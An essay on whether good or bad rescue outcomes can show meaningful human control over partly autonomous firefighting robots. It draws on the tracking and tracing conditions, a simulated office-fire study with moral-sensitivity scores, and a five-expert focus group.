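# Whether good or bad outcomes can be used as evidence of meaningful human control in human–robot teams

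## What meaningful human control is, and what counts as an outcome

Firefighting robots carry cameras, temperature sensors and a fire hose into buildings that are too dangerous for people. Firefighters steer most of them by remote control. *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming* (Verhagen, 2026) describes the first deployment of one such robot by the Dutch fire brigade Limburg-Noord, at a large shop fire on 13 May 2025. The robot sprayed water from outside, then went inside, where there were hazardous substances. The brigade wants a robot that does more by itself, because remote steering gets harder as visibility drops and adds to an already heavy workload.

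Suppose a partly autonomous robot searches a burning office building while its operator, a firefighter outside, follows the search on a screen and exchanges messages with the robot. The robot finds two people, and both get out alive. The rescue alone does not show that the operator was in control. The operator may have weighed the dangers and directed the robot accordingly, or may have been busy with the radio while the robot made a good decision on its own.

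Meaningful human control is control that lets people steer a system according to their moral reasons and keeps them properly responsible for what it does. People can have more or less of it. A human–robot team is one or more people and a partly autonomous machine sharing a task. Researchers often study such teams in simulated tasks, with a software agent in place of the robot.

### From weapons to fire engines

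The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced it in a 2013 report on British weapon systems. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, it had become a central theme of United Nations talks on such weapons by 2014. The word "meaningful" is meant to address the worry that a rule requiring only a person "in the loop" can easily be met by someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light goes on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, explain that this is not enough, because such a person may lack information or options, influence only the parts of the process that matter least morally, or misunderstand what the machine can do.

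That complaint is not specific to weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that transport accidents and healthcare practices can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) lists others' later applications of the idea to surgical robots, diagnostic algorithms, autonomous vehicles and smart homes. A robot also has no legal position, so when its conduct breaches a guideline, a human has to answer for it.

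Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024) observe in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting* that meaningful human control is increasingly a requirement for robots with adjustable autonomy, but that the designers of those robots lack the means to measure it. Similarly, the European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a central safeguard for high-risk systems. When meaningful human control is required, the manufacturer, the fire brigade or an inspector must be able to show that a given robot meets the requirement. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) therefore argue in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that nobody can impose meaningful human control as a non-negotiable requirement without some way to verify and measure it. Outcomes are the most readily available evidence, since a brigade knows how many people it rescued. It is less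 clear how much that evidence is worth, and Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman asked five experts about this.

### Tracking and tracing

Meaningful human control has no generally accepted definition. The research on firefighting robots uses Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, which they adapted from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

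Under the **tracking condition**, a system must "demonstrably and verifiably be responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defines tracking counterfactually, so a system tracks a reason if a change in that reason would have changed what the system did. Take, for example, a firefighting guideline to evacuate victims first when smoke spreads fast and nobody knows where the fire started. A robot that evacuates first in these conditions may be tracking the reasons behind the guideline, or it may always evacuate first, even when the smoke is slow, the source is known and the operator would have good reason to put the fire out first. Both robots behave identically when the smoke is fast and the source is unknown, although only the first is tracking the reasons behind the guideline.

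The machine must also track the facts on which the reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It relied on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A robot that recognised victims by a similarly accidental feature would fail in the same way.

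The relevant reasons may belong to the operator, a designer, a legislator or, in the fire, whoever wrote the brigade's guidelines. Some reasons are closer to the action than others. An intention to take over one decision is close to it, while a plan to rescue everybody in the building is remote. A robot might obey every button press and still search the offices in an order that defeats the rescue plan.

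Kozlovski points out that weighing reasons against each other does not always favour one course of action. If sending firefighters in might save a victim but might also kill a firefighter, sending them in and holding them back may both be defensible. In that case, there is no single correct behaviour to check the robot against.

The **tracing condition** requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who can understand both what the system is capable of and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. An operator meets this condition if they know that the robot can misjudge a situation and that, if it leaves somebody behind, the victim's family may justly demand an explanation from them. The same person must have both kinds of understanding. If the programmers know the robot's limits but regard its use as the brigade's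 responsibility, while the operator accepts responsibility but overrates the robot, nobody meets the condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and call the result a responsibility gap.

Some people dispute that both conditions matter for responsibility. Verhagen and colleagues report the objection that a moral reason is a fact that is the same for everyone, so a robot's responsiveness to it cannot single out one person as responsible. Anyone who accepts this objection will rely on tracing alone, as some attempts to measure control do.

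### How a robot and its operator divide decisions

In dynamic task allocation, the robot passes morally sensitive decisions to the human and makes the rest itself, and the human can override this division at any time. A situation is morally sensitive if a decision in it can affect someone's welfare, rights or values. The arrangement is a compromise between requiring human approval for every move, which would save the operator no work, and requiring none, which would leave life-and-death decisions to the robot.

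The robot therefore needs some way to recognise moral sensitivity, and designers have to supply it before the mission. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025), in *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams*, did so for a simulated office fire, together with the Rotterdam fire brigade. Expert firefighters named the features that mattered most to them. Then 54 people rated how morally sensitive they found a set of described situations, and the researchers fitted a formula to the ratings for each of four decisions:

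- whether to go on searching for victims or switch to fighting the fire
- whether to extinguish or evacuate first on finding a mildly injured victim in a burning office
- whether to send firefighters in to locate the source of the fire
- whether to send them in to rescue a critically injured victim

For the choice between extinguishing and evacuating, the formula is

*M* = 2.20 + 0.31 *V* − 0.41 *N* − 2.22 *S* + 1.73 *U*

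where *M* is the predicted moral sensitivity on a scale from zero to six and *V* is the number of victims. The other letters stand for one or zero: *N* is one if smoke spreads at normal speed, *S* is one if it spreads slowly, and *U* is one if the source of the fire is unknown. With two victims, fast smoke and an unknown source, *M* comes to 4.55. With two victims, slow smoke and a known source, it drops to 0.60.

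Whenever one of the four decisions comes up during the mission, the robot computes this score and compares it with a fixed threshold. If the score is above the threshold, the robot hands the decision to the operator; otherwise it makes the decision itself. Either way, it tells the operator what the options are and who will decide, and the operator can press a button to reverse the allocation. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman built two versions of the robot, with thresholds of 3.5 and 5.0. At the example's score of 4.55, the first version hands the decision to the operator, while the second, more autonomous version keeps it.

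The scheme is weakest when the robot fails to hand over a sensitive decision, because only the operator can then catch the mistake. To classify what the operator does when the robot keeps a decision, Verhagen and colleagues use signal detection theory, a standard way of scoring how well an observer tells a signal from its absence.

| The robot keeps a decision that is… | Operator intervenes | Operator does not intervene |
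|---|---|---|
| morally sensitive (the robot is wrong to keep it) | Hit | Miss |
| not morally sensitive (the robot is right to keep it) | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The hit rate is the number of hits divided by hits plus misses. If the robot wrongly keeps ten decisions and the operator takes back seven of them, the hit rate is 0.7. The hit rate does not count false alarms. Verhagen and colleagues consider false alarms less of a problem for control because they take up time but leave the decision with a human.

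These labels are less objective than they look, because calling something a miss requires already knowing that the decision was morally sensitive, and no instrument measures that. In the simulation, the researchers set the threshold at 4.2, the score at which the people they had surveyed began to feel uncomfortable about a machine deciding, and they concede that no absolute standard exists. An operator who takes back the decision that scored 4.55 therefore scores a hit, but the same action would have been a false alarm if the threshold had been 5.0.

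### Three levels of outcome

An outcome is whatever the team produces. People who cite outcomes as evidence of control may mean results in the world, the compliance of decisions with guidelines, or the operator's responses to the robot. These depend to different degrees on what the humans understood and did. The more an outcome depends on other causes, the less evidence of human control it can provide.

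Results in the world are the outcomes most distant from the operator's decisions. How many victims survive depends on the operator, but also on the building, the smoke and luck. In Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman's simulation, iron sometimes fell from the roof and blocked the exit after a decision to extinguish first, and the fire sometimes spread after a decision to evacuate first. Two operators could therefore make the same choice for the same reasons and get different results.

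Compliance with guidelines is closer to meaningful human control than outcomes are, because it concerns the decision itself rather than what followed. In the fire simulation, for example, one can check whether the team evacuated first when the smoke was spreading fast and the source was unknown, and whether it kept firefighters out of rooms hot enough for the substances inside to ignite by themselves. van der Waa and colleagues treat such compliance as a measurable dimension of meaningful human control, alongside the control that people report having experienced. They reasonably distinguish it from compliance with moral values, because one can keep every rule and still act badly. However, they compare the whole team's behaviour with the guidelines, and a team can behave well because of its software. Both robots in the simulation followed firefighting guidelines as far as possible, whatever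 the operator was doing. Their compliance may well be evidence of control by the people who programmed them, whose reasons count for tracking as much as anybody's, but it is weak evidence of control by the operator.

The operator's responses are the outcome closest to meaningful human control, because a hit is something a human did when the robot had got the division of labour wrong. But a hit is not control itself, since a nervous operator who takes back every decision without reading the messages will have a perfect hit rate and may understand nothing about the robot.

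The same simulation, in which 72 people worked with both robots, shows how far the levels can diverge. The teams rescued between 82 and 100 percent of the victims, and most participants rescued everybody. The researchers found no effect of the robot's autonomy on this figure. Yet when the more autonomous robot kept sensitive decisions, those that scored 4.2 or higher, participants took back only about 27 percent of them on average, with wide differences from person to person. Survivor counts alone would have made the teams look nearly faultless and would not have shown how seldom most operators stepped in on sensitive decisions.

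## The argument that outcomes are neither necessary nor sufficient for control

A good outcome is sufficient for meaningful human control only if no team can get one without control, and necessary only if no team under control can get a bad one. Neither condition holds, and a single possible counterexample is enough to refute each.

A single fire scenario can illustrate all the cases. A robot finds two people with mild injuries in a burning office. Smoke is spreading fast and nobody knows where the fire started, so the guideline to evacuate victims first applies. The guideline settles a real conflict between evacuating people first and fighting the fire first. *FireGround* (2026), a benchmark for the decisions of firefighting robots in homes, includes a task with the same choice. Putting out a nearby fire first can reduce a civilian's exposure during the rescue, but it delays the evacuation.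 Either order can save people or kill them, depending on how the fire develops.

| | Good outcome: both victims survive | Bad outcome: a victim dies |
|---|---|---|
| **Control present** | The robot evacuates first because the reasons behind the guideline apply, and its operator understands what it can and cannot do. The exit stays clear. | The operator makes a mistake; or the decision is sound and the fire cuts off the exit anyway; or the operator knowingly uses the robot for a bad purpose. |
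| **Control absent** | The robot always evacuates first, whatever the fire. Here its habit happens to match the guideline. | The robot always puts the fire out first. Nobody in the brigade knows this, and the smoke reaches the victims. |

The argument rests on the two cells in which control and outcome come apart.

### A good outcome without control

The robot that always starts by evacuating gets both victims out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say such a system is not under meaningful human control, no matter how efficient it is or how worthy the goals it achieves. They compare it to a person acting under the influence of a powerful drug or a phobia, whose mind causes the behaviour but does not rationally govern it.

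A fixed habit does not by itself prove that control is missing, though. The programmers may have chosen "evacuate first" with the guideline in mind, and the brigade may send the robot only into buildings where smoke is spreading fast from an unknown source. The robot is then rigid, but people have made sure that its behaviour is appropriate. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly hold that a self-driving car that cannot safely interact with cyclists may remain under control if the road design keeps cyclists out of its way.

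So the robot belongs in this cell only if it matches the guideline by coincidence. Suppose the manufacturer adapted it from a warehouse robot and left in an old default that the brigade has never heard of, and the brigade uses the robot at every kind of fire. The two victims survive, as they would have with the carefully deployed robot, and an inspector who knows only about the rescue cannot tell which robot carried it out.

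### A bad outcome with control

Cases of bad luck show most clearly that a bad outcome can occur under good control. Suppose an operator who knows the robot well lets it evacuate victims first. While the robot is escorting one victim, the fire spreads and cuts off the other, who dies. The decision was right on the information available, and the robot would have acted differently if there had been reason to, so the death is not evidence of poor control.

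*Responsibility, Control, and Omissions* describes a man, John, who is walking along a beach and decides not to try to save a drowning child. The child drowns one second later and would have drowned even if John had tried. It therefore seems that John is not responsible for failing to save the child, although he may well be responsible for deciding not to try. Similarly, an operator who abandons a victim whom nobody could have reached may deserve blame for the decision, but we cannot judge that decision by the victim's death.

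Operator error can also lead to a bad outcome under meaningful human control. For example, the robot may hand the decision to the operator, who confuses this office with one where a crew has already found the source, and orders the robot to put the fire out first. The operator had the information, time and authority to decide well, but decided badly. One of the experts whom Verhagen and colleagues consulted also made this point. Fischer and Ravizza's theory, from which the tracking condition derives, allows for such errors. It requires only *moderate* responsiveness, which means that the process leading to a decision must recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. One lapse is compatible with this requirement. Repeated lapses, or a lapse that a confusing screen made likely, would be more worrying because they would suggest that the operator never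 properly understood the situation.

Finally, people can use a system they control for a bad end. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the laws of armed conflict but uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They count the weapon as under meaningful human control because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are wrong, and because the commander understands both the weapon and their own culpability. Similarly, the operator in the office fire could make the robot save a company's servers first, knowing that the victims may die. If a victim did die, the operator would be at fault because they controlled the robot.

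This last example is disputable, because the tracking condition concerns the moral reasons *relevant* in the circumstances, and a wish to save servers at the cost of lives hardly seems to be one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that deciding which reasons are relevant is itself a moral judgement, so two people can accept the condition but disagree about whether a system meets it.

### Why one run cannot show tracking

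These cases are easy to construct because tracking concerns what the robot would have done if the reasons had been different, whereas an outcome comes from what it actually did.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word "tracking" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, and they explain the theory with a tennis example. Some viewers are watching the Wimbledon final, in which Federer is about to beat Nadal. While they are making coffee, rain stops play and the BBC shows the previous year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewers come back, see Federer serve for the match without realising it is a replay, and switch off the television, convinced that he is the new champion. The real match later resumes, and Federer wins it. The viewers' belief is true and they had good grounds for it, but they would have believed the same thing if he had lost. On Nozick's account, they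 therefore did not know that he was champion.

The robot that evacuates out of habit resembles these viewers. It does the right thing, but it would have done the same thing if that had been wrong. For a robot to track the reasons for evacuating first, three statements must be true of it:

- There is good reason to evacuate first, and the robot does so.
- If there had been good reason to put the fire out first, the robot would have done that instead.
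- If the circumstances had differed only in ways that do not matter morally, such as the colour of the office walls, the robot would still have evacuated first.

A single successful rescue bears out the opening statement and leaves the other two untested.

Observing one rescue leaves many possible policies that the robot could be following. Suppose that only two facts matter, namely whether the smoke is spreading fast and whether anybody knows the source. There are then four kinds of fire, and a robot that either evacuates or extinguishes first in each kind can follow any of 2⁴ = 16 policies. Seeing it evacuate first in fast smoke with an unknown source rules out eight of them. The remaining eight include both evacuating first only in that kind of fire and always evacuating first. If a third fact matters, such as whether the victims can walk, there are eight kinds of fire and 256 policies,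 and observing one rescue leaves 128 of them possible.

In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the alternative scenarios serve to identify a disposition of the actual mechanism. Examining the mechanism itself can sometimes reveal that disposition without more fires. For example, the formula from the simulated office fire gave a score of 4.55 for conditions like these. If somebody had known the source, the score would have been 2.82, and the robot with the lower threshold would have kept the decision instead of handing it over. An inspector could work this out from the formula but not from the rescue. A robot that had learned its behaviour from data would have no such short formula, so inspectors would have to rely more on tests.

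A log of the operator's commands is also not enough to show whether the operator had control. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts classic engineering theories, which emphasise the causal link between a controller and a machine, with an account based on how far the machine's behaviour can vary with the controller's reasons. An operator may press "evacuate" on a robot that was about to evacuate anyway and would have done so even if given the opposite command. The log would look the same as if the command had caused the evacuation.

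### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza call the kind of control that responsibility requires *guidance control*, and set out their account of it in 1998. In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) distinguishes it from regulative control, which a person has only if they could have done otherwise. He illustrates the difference with a voter called Jones, who is deciding between Gore and Bush. Unknown to Jones, a neurosurgeon has put a device in his brain that will make him choose Gore if he is about to choose Bush. Jones thinks it over and votes for Gore of his own accord, so the device does nothing.

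Jones would have voted for Gore whether or not the device intervened. Fischer still holds him responsible for his actual vote, but would not hold him responsible for a vote that the device had produced. The outcome is the same in both cases, but Jones has guidance control only when the device does not produce his vote. Fischer concludes that we should look at "the properties of the causal process that issues in the behavior".

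The philosopher Keith Wyma, whom Fischer discusses, does not accept this. Wyma recalls first riding a bicycle without training wheels while his father ran alongside, ready to catch him. He could not have fallen, but he could have faltered, and he argues that the ride was his own achievement because he did not. Fischer replies that the ride was his because of the way he pedalled and balanced. Their disagreement hardly matters for judging outcomes, because neither philosopher thinks that the boy's staying upright settles whether the ride was his.

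The theory can use a test about alternatives without requiring that people have them, because the test concerns the process that actually operated. In Jones's case that process was his own deliberation, which could have responded to good reasons for choosing Bush, even though the device would then have overruled it.

The relevant process is harder to identify in a human–robot team. Suppose a fail-safe makes the robot evacuate first whenever smoke spreads fast, and the operator, unaware of this, orders an evacuation for good reasons. If the process consists of the operator's reasoning and the command link, the robot responded to the operator's reasons. If it also includes the fail-safe, the robot would have evacuated whatever the operator thought, and it was tracking the reasons of whoever installed the fail-safe. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply their condition to the whole system,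 including any software between the human and the effects, which favours including the fail-safe. The survival of the two victims is consistent with either answer.

Guidance control also requires that the process be the person's own, and here too a person can be responsible for an outcome even when it is not evidence of control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of someone who decides an important matter by tossing a coin. That person knows the method is random and has to accept being held accountable for the result. An operator who knows that the robot always evacuates first, and still sends it into any fire, is similarly answerable for what follows. If the victims live, the operator was lucky, because the process ignored the reasons for and against.

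### Whose control the outcome would show

Suppose we knew what the robot would do in every kind of fire, and it always responded to the right reasons. If moral reasons are the same for everyone, it would still be unclear which human was responsible. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp raised this objection in 2022.

The objection depends on an ambiguity in the word "reason". A motivating reason is a mental state that moves somebody to act, such as the operator's belief that nobody knows the source. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, such as the speed of the smoke. According to Baum and colleagues, Veluwenkamp argues that meaningful human control requires a system to track normative reasons, not just whatever moves its user. The theory of guidance control supports this. Addicts act on very strong motivating reasons, yet Fischer and Ravizza hold that addiction can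 excuse them.

But many normative reasons belong to no particular person. Consequentialists, for example, hold roughly that whatever makes the world better is a reason for anyone to act. On this view, the speed of the smoke gives the operator, the programmer and the officer who wrote the guideline the same reason to evacuate first. A robot that responds to it is responding to the reasons of all three, so its responsiveness cannot show which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp would therefore use tracing alone to answer that question.

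Baum and colleagues reply that a reason can belong to a person because of her role. They discuss a researcher whose AI agent handles her correspondence. She has a duty to make time for her students because she supervises them, even if that duty ultimately rests on considerations anyone could share. A system that tracks such reasons tracks *her* reasons, and she is responsible as the holder of the role. They accept that the account therefore applies only when someone holds a suitable role.

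If Veluwenkamp is right, outcomes can at most bear on tracking. Even a flawless record of rescues would not identify the person responsible, because that requires finding out what the operator and the programmers understood. If Baum and colleagues are right, a robot's behaviour might reveal whose reasons it tracks, but only where people in different roles have reason to want different things. For example, an operator responsible for the victims on one floor may want them evacuated first, while the officer in command, who is responsible for crews on every floor, may need the fire out first to keep a stairwell open. When smoke is spreading fast from an unknown source and no crew is at risk, both have reason to evacuate first, so the rescue cannot show whose reasons the robot was following.

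Requiring the robot to track normative reasons would also change how some of the bad outcomes are classified. A robot that obeys a mistaken or callous operator follows that person's motives when the facts count against doing so, and therefore fails to track normative reasons on that occasion. The death that results from bad luck is still a case of control under either reading, which is enough to show that control does not require a good outcome.

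### Definitions and purposes that refer to results

Some accounts tie control more closely to results. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish quote an earlier definition by Boardman and Butcher that describes human control as the ability to make "timely, informed choices" that influence AI-based systems and "enable the best possible operational outcomes". Read literally, this might suggest that a team with poor results was not under control.

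The definition does not support that inference. It describes an ability, and people can fail to use an ability or use it without success. The best possible outcome of a fire may also include a death. Boardman and Butcher referred to outcomes because they wanted to cover both meaningful control, which concerns legal and ethical obligations, and effective control, which concerns performance. Their NATO team broke human control down into six dimensions, none of which is a result: the human's freedom of choice, ability to change the system's behaviour, time to decide, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and ability to predict what it will do. One could assess all six for the operator at the office fire before knowing whether the victims had survived. A later NATO group replaced the best possible outcomes with the more modest aim of enabling a desired effect or preventing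 an undesired one.

Better outcomes can also be a reason for wanting control, as two of Verhagen and colleagues' experts remarked, but this does not make them evidence that control exists. Similarly, people take medicine to recover, but their recovery does not show that they took it.

Nor are better outcomes the only reason. Davidovic (2023), in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI*, distinguishes five purposes that human control can serve. One is safety and precision. If the brigade wants an operator because a human and a robot together make fewer mistakes than the robot alone, then only evidence about results can show whether it is right, and the same evidence should decide whether the operator approves each move, supervises, or merely decides when to send the robot in. Davidovic's other purposes depend much less on results:

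- **Responsibility and accountability.** Somebody must answer for harm, and an arbitrary assignment of control may serve this purpose as long as it is clear.
- **Morality and dignity.** Some people hold that a machine should not make decisions about life and death, even if it makes them accurately.
- **Democratic engagement and consent.** Those whom a decision affects should be able to question it, as when a prisoner challenges a risk score in a parole hearing.
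- **Institutional stability.** Visible human involvement can sustain public trust even where it does not alter safety statistics, as with a human backup for a self-driving car.

If a brigade wanted an operator mainly so that a victim's family would have someone to question, it could achieve that aim without saving any more people, or save everyone and still not achieve it.

Human control may even conflict with good outcomes. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health*, a review of the medical literature, counts 59 passages that endorse meaningful human control as a guiding principle and six that criticise it. According to one of the six, doctors may have to give up this control in some emergencies, for the patient's benefit, and let robots carry out tasks unconditionally. This is a minority view, but it makes sense only if a patient can do well, or even better, without human control.

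### Whether control that changed nothing would be pointless

An obvious objection to this argument is that control must affect outcomes in at least some cases, because if it never made any difference to who lived and who died, it would be hard to see why anyone should insist on it.

The complaint is much weaker when applied to a single fire than to all fires together. Suppose the robot misjudges one fire in twenty and the operator corrects seven misjudgements out of ten. In 200 fires, the operator then changes the robot's decision seven times. In the other 193, the robot does what it would have done without an operator. Some of the seven corrections may not affect who survives either, because the exit may be blocked whichever order the team chooses. The operator's control raises the chance of a good outcome and is worth having for that reason, but in almost every individual fire the result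 would have been the same without it. The operator has just as much control when they understand the situation, see that the robot is right and leave it alone as when they change its decision.

A harder case is an operator who makes no difference in any fire. Perhaps the robot would not have responded to the operator whatever happened. Boardman and McNeish describe a concern in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons about *nominal human control*, in which an organisation includes people mainly to satisfy a policy and they have little or no power over what the system does. The complaint is justified here, but such operators have no meaningful control to begin with, because the robot does not track their reasons.

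The robot may instead have been right every time, so that an attentive operator with a working override never needed to use it. The operator still had control. Fischer gives one reason to value something similar. He imagines a sculptor who makes a statue identical to the one a friend would otherwise have made. Fischer writes, "He does not make a difference; but he does make a statement." He thinks we value responsible action in a similar way, as a form of self-expression, though he grants that reasonable people can disagree.

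This is not a very convincing defence of operators at fires, since brigades don't buy robots to help their staff express themselves. Davidovic's purposes are a better basis for the reply. An operator who never has to intervene can still be answerable to the victims' families, and anyone who objects to machines making life-and-death decisions will want a human to decide even if the machine would have made the same decision.

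The complaint holds for safety. If a brigade compared many fires with and without an operator in control and found no difference in deaths or injuries, it would have no safety reason to keep the operator. Davidovic's test for this purpose is "whatever works more effectively". But the comparison would measure the value of control, and to make it, the brigade would already need some way other than outcomes to tell which teams had been under control.

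## What five experts concluded: outcomes can verify control but not evaluate it

Outcomes may still be useful as evidence of control, even if they cannot settle whether a team was under control. Verhagen and colleagues held a focus group with five experts to look for ways to measure control numerically, and the value of outcomes as evidence came up there. The researchers concluded that people can use outcomes to verify meaningful human control, but that the degree of control depends on the reasons behind those outcomes.

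### One conversation among five people

One expert worked in engineering, one in law, one in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) and two in computer science. All had published on meaningful human control, and four had written about how to operationalise it, or turn it into something observable. They met once, online, for about an hour and a half. To draw strong reactions, the researchers presented six provocatively worded statements about the firefighting robot that passes morally sensitive decisions to its operator.

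| Statement | How the experts responded |
|---|---|
| Only subjective measures can capture the tracing condition. | One expert thought that, for a specific scenario, a test could measure objectively how well the operator understands the robot. |
| The cascade approach, a method of scoring traceability, covers every aspect of tracing. | Some thought that it misses aspects, and most said that the answer depends on the context. |
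| A minimum score on the cascade approach should decide whether tracing is sufficient. | All five preferred to aim for the highest possible score. |
| If an operator misses a decision because they do not realise it is morally sensitive, the robot is not under meaningful human control. | Most said that control is then low, and all wanted to know why the operator did not realise it. |
| If the operator does realise it but is too overloaded to act, the robot is still under meaningful human control. | All five disagreed. |
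| The hit rate matters for control, but the share of the operator's interventions that were necessary does not. | Two experts explicitly agreed. |

None of these statements is directly about whether good or bad results are evidence of control. The experts came to that question while discussing hits and misses, and it became the largest theme the researchers found, with seven of the eleven sub-themes.

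Verhagen and colleagues analysed the transcript by reflexive thematic analysis, in which a researcher labels passages, groups the labels into candidate themes and revises these until each expresses a central idea. One person did the coding, guided by earlier literature and the team's own ideas for measuring control, and kept the labels close to what the experts had explicitly said. Ten candidate themes became six:

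- The cascade approach is a valuable tool for quantifying traceability.
- Meaningful human control is a spectrum.
- Team and system outcomes are proxies for control.
- Context and assumptions are crucial when people study, define or evaluate control.
- Measuring control produces requirements for a robot's design, and the design can itself provide control.
- One can operationalise control without quantifying it.

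Only one researcher coded the conversation, so nobody checked whether a second person would have found the same themes. Readers used to experiments may regard this as a flaw. Braun and Clarke, who developed reflexive thematic analysis, argue in *One size fits all?* that the method doesn't need such a check. They treat the researcher's subjectivity as a resource, so they consider a research team unnecessary and agreement between coders meaningless as a mark of quality. This is a fair defence of the procedure, but the themes are still one researcher's reading of a conversation, made while looking for ways to measure control, so they can't be treated as a neutral count of what experts believe.

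The researchers also acknowledge that one could repeat the session with other experts until reaching saturation, the point at which further sessions add nothing new. Braun and Clarke, in *To saturate or not to saturate?*, argue that saturation does not suit the method either, because researchers generate themes by interpreting the data, and another interpretation is always possible. A second group would still have been useful for finding out whether other experts share this group's view of outcomes.

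### How the discussion of outcomes went

Most of the experts agreed that control can be present when the outcome is bad and absent when it is good. The small number of experts matters little, because the office fire cases establish the same point by argument.

The experts were less united on what outcomes can show. One questioned whether it was correct to assess control by outcomes at all. Another agreed that outcomes alone cannot determine whether control is present, but replied that "you can use outcomes to see whether they are in accordance with guidelines". This expert added that outcomes can be used to verify that control is present, but not to evaluate it. The first expert then agreed and suggested, "Maybe the outcomes can be indirect evidence of meaningful human control."

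The distinction between verifying and evaluating therefore comes from one expert, and Verhagen and colleagues paraphrase it. The remark they quote, about guidelines, is narrower. The objector also changed position only modestly, since one can doubt that outcomes measure control and still accept that they may be indirect evidence of it. The argument may have persuaded this expert, or the two experts may never have disagreed much.

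The experts still differed on some points. Most saw value in quantifying control but thought it very hard to do accurately, while one maintained that an entirely qualitative approach could work. Two thought that outcomes from enough situations would give a good picture, even though a single outcome can mislead. Several wanted to consider the robot's designer as well as its operator, and one said that control is present if *either* of them can influence the situation in a way that makes human control meaningful. On that view, control was not necessarily absent from a rescue in which the operator played no part, because the designer may have provided it.

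These conclusions are the experts' opinions. The five experts had ninety minutes to discuss six statements, which is about three minutes per person for each statement. Nobody in the study measured how much control an operator had and compared it with the results of a fire, and none of the experts had firefighting as their field. The researchers question how well their proposals would carry over to other systems. Verhagen repeats the finding in his dissertation and reports using the resulting method in the experiment with 72 participants, but using the method does not show that it measures the right thing. The focus group is best read as a source of arguments, and the argument about verification needs closer examination than the experts had time to give it.

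### Control as a matter of degree

Two experts said that meaningful human control is a spectrum, and the others seemed to agree. One of the two said that control is never complete and never zero. For example, two operators may understand the robot equally well, but one has thirty seconds to reverse its decision and the other has five. Both have some control, but the operator with thirty seconds has more. If both let the robot evacuate the victims, the outcome is the same.

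The same thinking led all five experts to reject a pass mark for traceability. They considered the scores too subjective, and one objected that a threshold automates a decision that the scores should only inform. Doing without a pass mark makes sense for a designer comparing two versions of a robot, who can choose the one with the higher score. It is less helpful to an inspector, who must approve or reject a single robot and so has to decide how much control is enough. Verhagen and colleagues note that the experts' view conflicts with earlier work on how much of each of four properties a human–robot team needs.

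If control comes in degrees, it is also less clear what it would mean to verify its *presence*. If control is never zero, some is always present and there is nothing to verify. If "present" means "enough", somebody has to say how much is enough, which the experts were unwilling to do for traceability. Perhaps "never zero" was an exaggeration, since another expert said that there would be no meaningful human control if the operator had no way of knowing that a decision was morally sensitive.

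### Checking a record and explaining it

Suppose a brigade runs 20 simulated fires in which smoke spreads fast and nobody knows the source, so the guideline is to evacuate victims first. The team does this in 19 of them. In the other, the robot puts the fire out first and the operator does not intervene.

The brigade verifies control, in the expert's sense, by comparing this record with the guideline. It finds that 19 decisions comply and one does not. The 19 compliant decisions are equally consistent with an operator who was in control and one who accepted whatever the robot proposed.

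To evaluate control, the brigade has to find out how much the operator had, and why. In the single breach, the operator may have misjudged the smoke reading, missed it while busy with the radio, or never received it because the robot did not send it. An operator who never received the reading had much less control than one who misjudged it, and the brigade would have to change the robot instead of retraining the person. The record contains the same breach in every case, so the brigade would have to examine what the screen displayed and ask the operator what they knew at the time. This is why Verhagen and colleagues added interviews to the method they later proposed.

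Comparing decisions with guidelines is much less work than explaining the decisions. It takes a log and a rule, so a brigade could do it after every mission. The brigade would also need to interview operators about the breaches and some of the compliant decisions. If it asked only about breaches, it would never discover that an operator had paid no attention during the 19 decisions that complied.

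### What engineers mean by verification

Engineers use "verification" to mean something more demanding than this comparison. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation*, a section of its systems engineering handbook, describes verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, including every statement of what it "shall" do. The proof can come from a test, an analysis, an inspection or a demonstration. *Identity verification*, a glossary entry from the American standards agency NIST, collects similar definitions. One, from the quality standard ISO 9000, requires objective evidence that a product fulfils its specified requirements. Another requires a test to prove that a system meets all its specified requirements.

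An engineer could do little with the requirement that "the robot shall be under meaningful human control", because no single test corresponds to it. The brigade would first have to break it down into requirements that somebody can check, for example:

- The robot shall pass every decision that scores above 3.5 for moral sensitivity to the operator.
- The operator shall be able to reverse an allocation at any time before the robot acts on it.
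- The operator shall be able to say, when asked, what the robot is about to do.
- The team shall evacuate victims first when smoke spreads fast and nobody knows the source.

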